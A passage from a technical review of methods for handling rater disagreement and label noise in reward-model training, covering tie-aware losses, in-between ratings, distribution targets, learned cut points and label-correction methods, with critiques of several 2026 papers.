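$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,e^{r_A}e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B})(\theta e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}$$

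The probability that B wins is the first formula with A and B swapped. (The paper attaches $\theta$ to the wrong term in the formula for A, so its three probabilities don't add up to 1 unless the scores are equal.) A larger $\theta$ makes ties more likely, and the team set it to 5 by experiment. With $\theta = 5$, the model predicts a tie with probability 2/3 when the scores are equal. For the frisbee clips, with scores of 3.4 and 2.5, it predicts a tie with probability 59.5%, a win for A with 33% and a win for B with 7.5%.

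The first formula equals $\sigma(r_A-r_B-\log\theta)$, so the model puts two cut points on the line of score differences, at $-\log\theta$ and $+\log\theta$, or about $\pm1.6$ when $\theta=5$. Raters can still hesitate between a tie and a narrow win, but a wrong choice there does less harm than reversing the winner, because the label records the second-best answer instead of the worst.

In training, the tie-aware loss pulled the scores of tied videos together while keeping large gaps between clear winners and losers. Lian and colleagues tried the same loss and found it barely more accurate than the plain version (77.8% against 77.6%). However, they created ties by pairing videos with the same pass or fail label, including failing videos of very different quality, rather than by having raters judge which videos were tied.

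Easy pairs can undo some of the benefit. Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, used the tie-aware loss on a dataset that mixed close pairs with easy ones, such as a real video paired with a generated one. The loss keeps falling as the score gap on an easy pair grows, and they found the model learned superficial signs of artificial video and became less sensitive to small differences. To counter this, they capped the gap counted for each easy pair at the average gap on the close pairs.

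### Labels for cases between two levels

Rating scales for single items can also let raters express doubt. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots recognise how urgently someone needs medical care. It uses four levels: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department now. Physicians could also answer A|B, B|C or C|D when two neighbouring levels were both reasonable.

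To measure agreement, Linzmayer and colleagues number the levels from 1 to 4 and treat an in-between label as a vote for both of its levels. The distance between two labels is the smallest squared gap between any level in one and any level in the other:

$$d(a,b)=\min_{i\in C(a),\;j\in C(b)}(i-j)^2$$

where $C(a)$ is the set of levels that label $a$ covers. A|B is at distance 0 from both A and B, 1 from C and 4 from D. A and B themselves are still at distance 1, so two physicians who each hesitate and then commit to different levels count as disagreeing, but either would agree with a colleague who recorded the doubt.

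Twenty emergency physicians labelled 667 cases, with five physicians labelling each case, and Krippendorff's alpha with this distance was 0.545. The team called a case ambiguous if the average distance between its raters' labels was above 0.75. Alpha was 0.041 on the 217 ambiguous cases and 0.863 on the other 450, though sorting cases by disagreement makes a large gap inevitable.

The 0.75 threshold is more informative than those two alphas. If five physicians split three to two between neighbouring levels, their average distance is only 0.6, so the case doesn't count as ambiguous. Even with full credit for in-between labels, a case can pass 0.75 only if at least two physicians are two or more levels apart. All 217 cases that passed, nearly a third of the total, therefore had a gap of at least two levels. Hesitation between neighbouring levels can't account for these gaps. The physicians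 may have weighed risks or filled in missing details differently.

No physicians labelled the same cases without the in-between options, so it isn't clear how much the options helped. The benchmark wasn't built to train reward models, but a team could turn the distance rule into a loss by penalising a score only when it falls outside the range the label covers. For an item labelled "3 or 4", any score from 3 to 4 would then have zero loss.

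### Keeping the spread of ratings

Reducing several ratings of one item to a single level loses information. The simplest way to keep some of it is to train on the unrounded average, so that two 3s and two 4s become 3.5. Collecting several ratings per item multiplies the cost of labelling, and the average discards how far apart the raters were.

You et al. use the spread of human ratings as well as the mean to train DeQA-Score, a model that rates image quality. The model assigns a probability to each of five words for quality levels, from "bad" to "excellent". For each training image, they fit a normal curve with the mean and variance of its human ratings. The target probability for each level is the area under the curve within half a point of that level. They then adjust the probabilities slightly so that they add up to 1 and preserve the original mean.

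Rounding had assigned their two well-exposed images to different levels. If both sets of ratings had a standard deviation of 0.6 (an invented figure), the targets would be as follows.

| | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average 3.38 | 7% | 51% | 39% | 3% |
| Average 3.49 | 5% | 46% | 45% | 5% |

Two nearly identical images now have nearly identical labels. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these labels and the model's probabilities, and the model's score is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. On three datasets, converting the average ratings into these labels and back changed the ratings by only 0.008 to 0.024 points, compared with about 0.3 for rounding. DeQA-Score's correlation with human scores was 1.3% higher than the baselines' on one familiar dataset and 4.6% higher on an unfamiliar one. These gains are much smaller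 than the improvement in the labels, as we would expect if a model trained on rounded labels already averages out much of the rounding error.

The method needs enough ratings to estimate a variance. With judgement noise of 0.2, three raters will all give a 3 to an item at 3.4 about a third of the time. The estimated variance is then zero, and the target is a single level again. A normal curve also misrepresents raters who are truly divided. If half choose 1 and half choose 5, the curve peaks at 3, which nobody chose. Using the observed share of each rating as the target would avoid that.

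You et al. also address differences in strictness between datasets, which can make the same score stand for quite different quality. When they train on several datasets, they add a loss based on Thurstone's model that compares images only with others from the same dataset. These comparisons would not change if one dataset's raters were all harsher by the same amount. The main loss uses the scores themselves, so the harsher ratings would still affect it.

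### Learning the cut points

A regression loss assumes that levels are evenly spaced, but a team can instead train the cut points along with the reward model. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, do this for graded comparisons, in which annotators choose one of seven labels from −3 (much worse) through 0 to +3 (much better). If $\Delta=r_A-r_B$ is the difference between two scores, the probability of a label is

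$$P(k)=\sigma(u_k-\Delta)-\sigma(l_k-\Delta)$$

where $l_k$ and $u_k$ are the cut points below and above label $k$. This is the cut-point model again, with a score difference in place of quality and logistic noise in place of normal noise. The loss is $-\log P(k)$ for the label that the annotator chose. For ratings of single outputs, the same formula works with the output's own score instead of $\Delta$.

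Suppose the cut points are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, and the reward model puts A ahead of B by 0.9. That difference falls in the range for +1, "slightly better". The loss is 1.41 if the annotator chose either +1 or +2, because the wider range of +2 makes up for its distance from 0.9. The loss is 3.92 if the annotator chose −3. A near miss has little influence on the model compared with a label at the wrong end of the scale.

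If the model fits every training label, scaling up all scores and cut points together lowers the loss further, so they can grow without limit. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large cut points. They also tried making the cut points symmetric, so that "better" and "worse" require equally large score differences, and this version usually did best.

They trained three language models on each of two HelpSteer datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. The symmetric version had a higher average than the best of three hand-tuned alternatives in seven of the twelve comparisons, a modest result that is weaker than the paper's description of "consistently" competitive or superior performance suggests. It did better at predicting preference strength. On 448 test pairs, it was within one level of the annotators' label 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for the alternatives,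 which had cut points fitted after training.

The paper also reports that the average size of the model's ranking errors fell by 87% compared with a plain Bradley-Terry model. Much of that drop could come from the penalty on cut points, which keeps all scores small and so makes the errors smaller too. The number of errors on the same benchmark, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, fell from 433 to 282.

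Afsharrad and colleagues then added noise to the training labels in two ways. In one set of runs they moved labels up or down by one level at random, and in the other they replaced labels with random ones. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, whose labels they did not change.

| Labels affected | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
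| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm, which is some of the best evidence that a reward model can tolerate one-step errors. However, the result also reflects the type of label. On this scale, a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie, or a tie into a slight preference, but it cannot reverse the winner. When two outputs are rated separately, one-level errors in their ratings can reverse which one is preferred.

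The paper attributes the result to the learned cut points, which it says absorb "systematic biases". But the labels were moved up or down with equal probability, so there was little bias to absorb, and ordinary averaging would explain the result at least as well. Testing the cut points' effect would require training models with the other losses on the same altered labels. The errors were also equally likely on all pairs, whereas real borderline errors would occur mostly on pairs near a cut point.

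### Correcting the labels

If a team already has both ratings and comparisons, it can use one to repair the other. In TrustRoboReward, Wang and colleagues look for the smallest change to the ratings that removes every conflict with the comparisons:

$$\min_{s'}\sum_i (s'_i-s_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad s'_1\le s'_2\le\dots\le s'_m$$

where the items run from worst to best according to the comparisons. Take two clips with true qualities of 3.45 and 3.55, on either side of a cut point. By bad luck, the first gets a 4 and the second a 3, but a comparison correctly favours the second. The method replaces both ratings with 3.5, which reduces each clip's error from 0.55 to 0.05. It then rounds both up to 4, and the errors are back to 0.55 and 0.45.

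Rounding removes almost all of the benefit. Wang and colleagues round because their model learns to write whole-number scores, but a model with a regression loss could learn from the 3.5s directly. Neither the rounded nor the unrounded scores record that the second clip is better, because the method counts only reversals as conflicts and accepts ties. The model has to learn that from the comparison itself during training.

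The method also needs comparisons that form a consistent order. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no set of scores can satisfy all three. Such cycles occurred in fewer than 1% of groups, and experts relabelled them. However, no group had more than three items, and larger groups of close items would probably contain more cycles.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, correct pass/fail labels without comparisons. They assume that each item has a true label and its own two error rates: $\mu$, the chance that a true pass appears as a fail, and $\nu$, the chance that a true fail appears as a pass. If the observed label $r$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the corrected label is

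$$\hat r=\frac{r-\nu}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

With $\mu=0.3$ and $\nu=0.1$, a pass becomes 1.5 and a fail becomes −0.17. If the item is truly good, 70% of raters pass it, and the average corrected label is $0.7\times1.5-0.3\times0.17=1$. If it is bad, only 10% pass it, and the average is 0. The corrected labels are therefore right on average, but any single one may be further from the true value than before. The final training step corrects the loss in the same way.

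Pan and colleagues find the error rates by training a small network on the noisy labels and a few clean ones, which make up 5% of the training data in the main tests. The network outputs two rates for each item. Training adjusts these rates until items with similar content have similar labels in the corrected and the clean data. Similarity is measured by optimal transport, the least change needed to turn one distribution into another.

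The tests of CleanRM used three datasets with labels deliberately flipped at rates that varied from item to item. On HelpSteer, a model trained directly on the noisy labels had an $R^2$ of −0.19, worse than predicting the average every time. Correction with one error rate for the whole dataset raised it to 0.10, and correction with a rate for each item raised it to 0.34. The best of 20 other methods reached 0.29. However, several of those methods had lower mean absolute error than CleanRM on every dataset.

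Items near a cut point are mislabeled more often than clear ones, so separate error rates should suit them, but the formula divides by zero at the cut point, where both rates approach 50%. Just short of that point, corrected labels become huge and erratic. It is also hard to define a clean label for an item that experts pass half the time. The "clean" labels in the experiments came from splitting existing ratings into two groups, so they contained any borderline errors the original raters had made.

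### Which remedy suits which cause

Most of these methods address more than borderline cases, and some are more useful for other causes of disagreement.

| Cause | Suitable remedy | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline items | Unrounded averages, the score distributions of You and colleagues, or learned cut points | The first two need several ratings per item |
| Different cut points | Comparisons, or ratings corrected to match them | Comparing many items takes far longer than rating them |
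| Unclear instructions | Specific questions with examples, as in the checklist of Xu and colleagues | Dozens of answers per item |
| Items that hardly differ | A tie option with the tie-aware loss, or pairs drawn from different prompts | Ties don't show which item is better |
| Careless or unstable raters | The item-by-item correction of Pan and colleagues | Someone must supply trustworthy labels |
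| Different tastes or values | Separate scores for each quality, or the observed share of each rating | The developer still has to decide whose preferences count |

The table omits pass/fail labels because they don't remove any of these causes. They reduce the number of items near a boundary, and they suit a team that only needs to know whether an output is acceptable. But raters can still disagree about where acceptable begins, just as they can about the boundaries between ratings on a longer scale.

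Learned cut points don't correct for differences in strictness between raters if all raters share them. A team could instead learn separate cut points for each rater, or a single severity value for each rater as in a many-facet Rasch model. Both options require that the raters' items overlap and that the dataset records who gave each rating.
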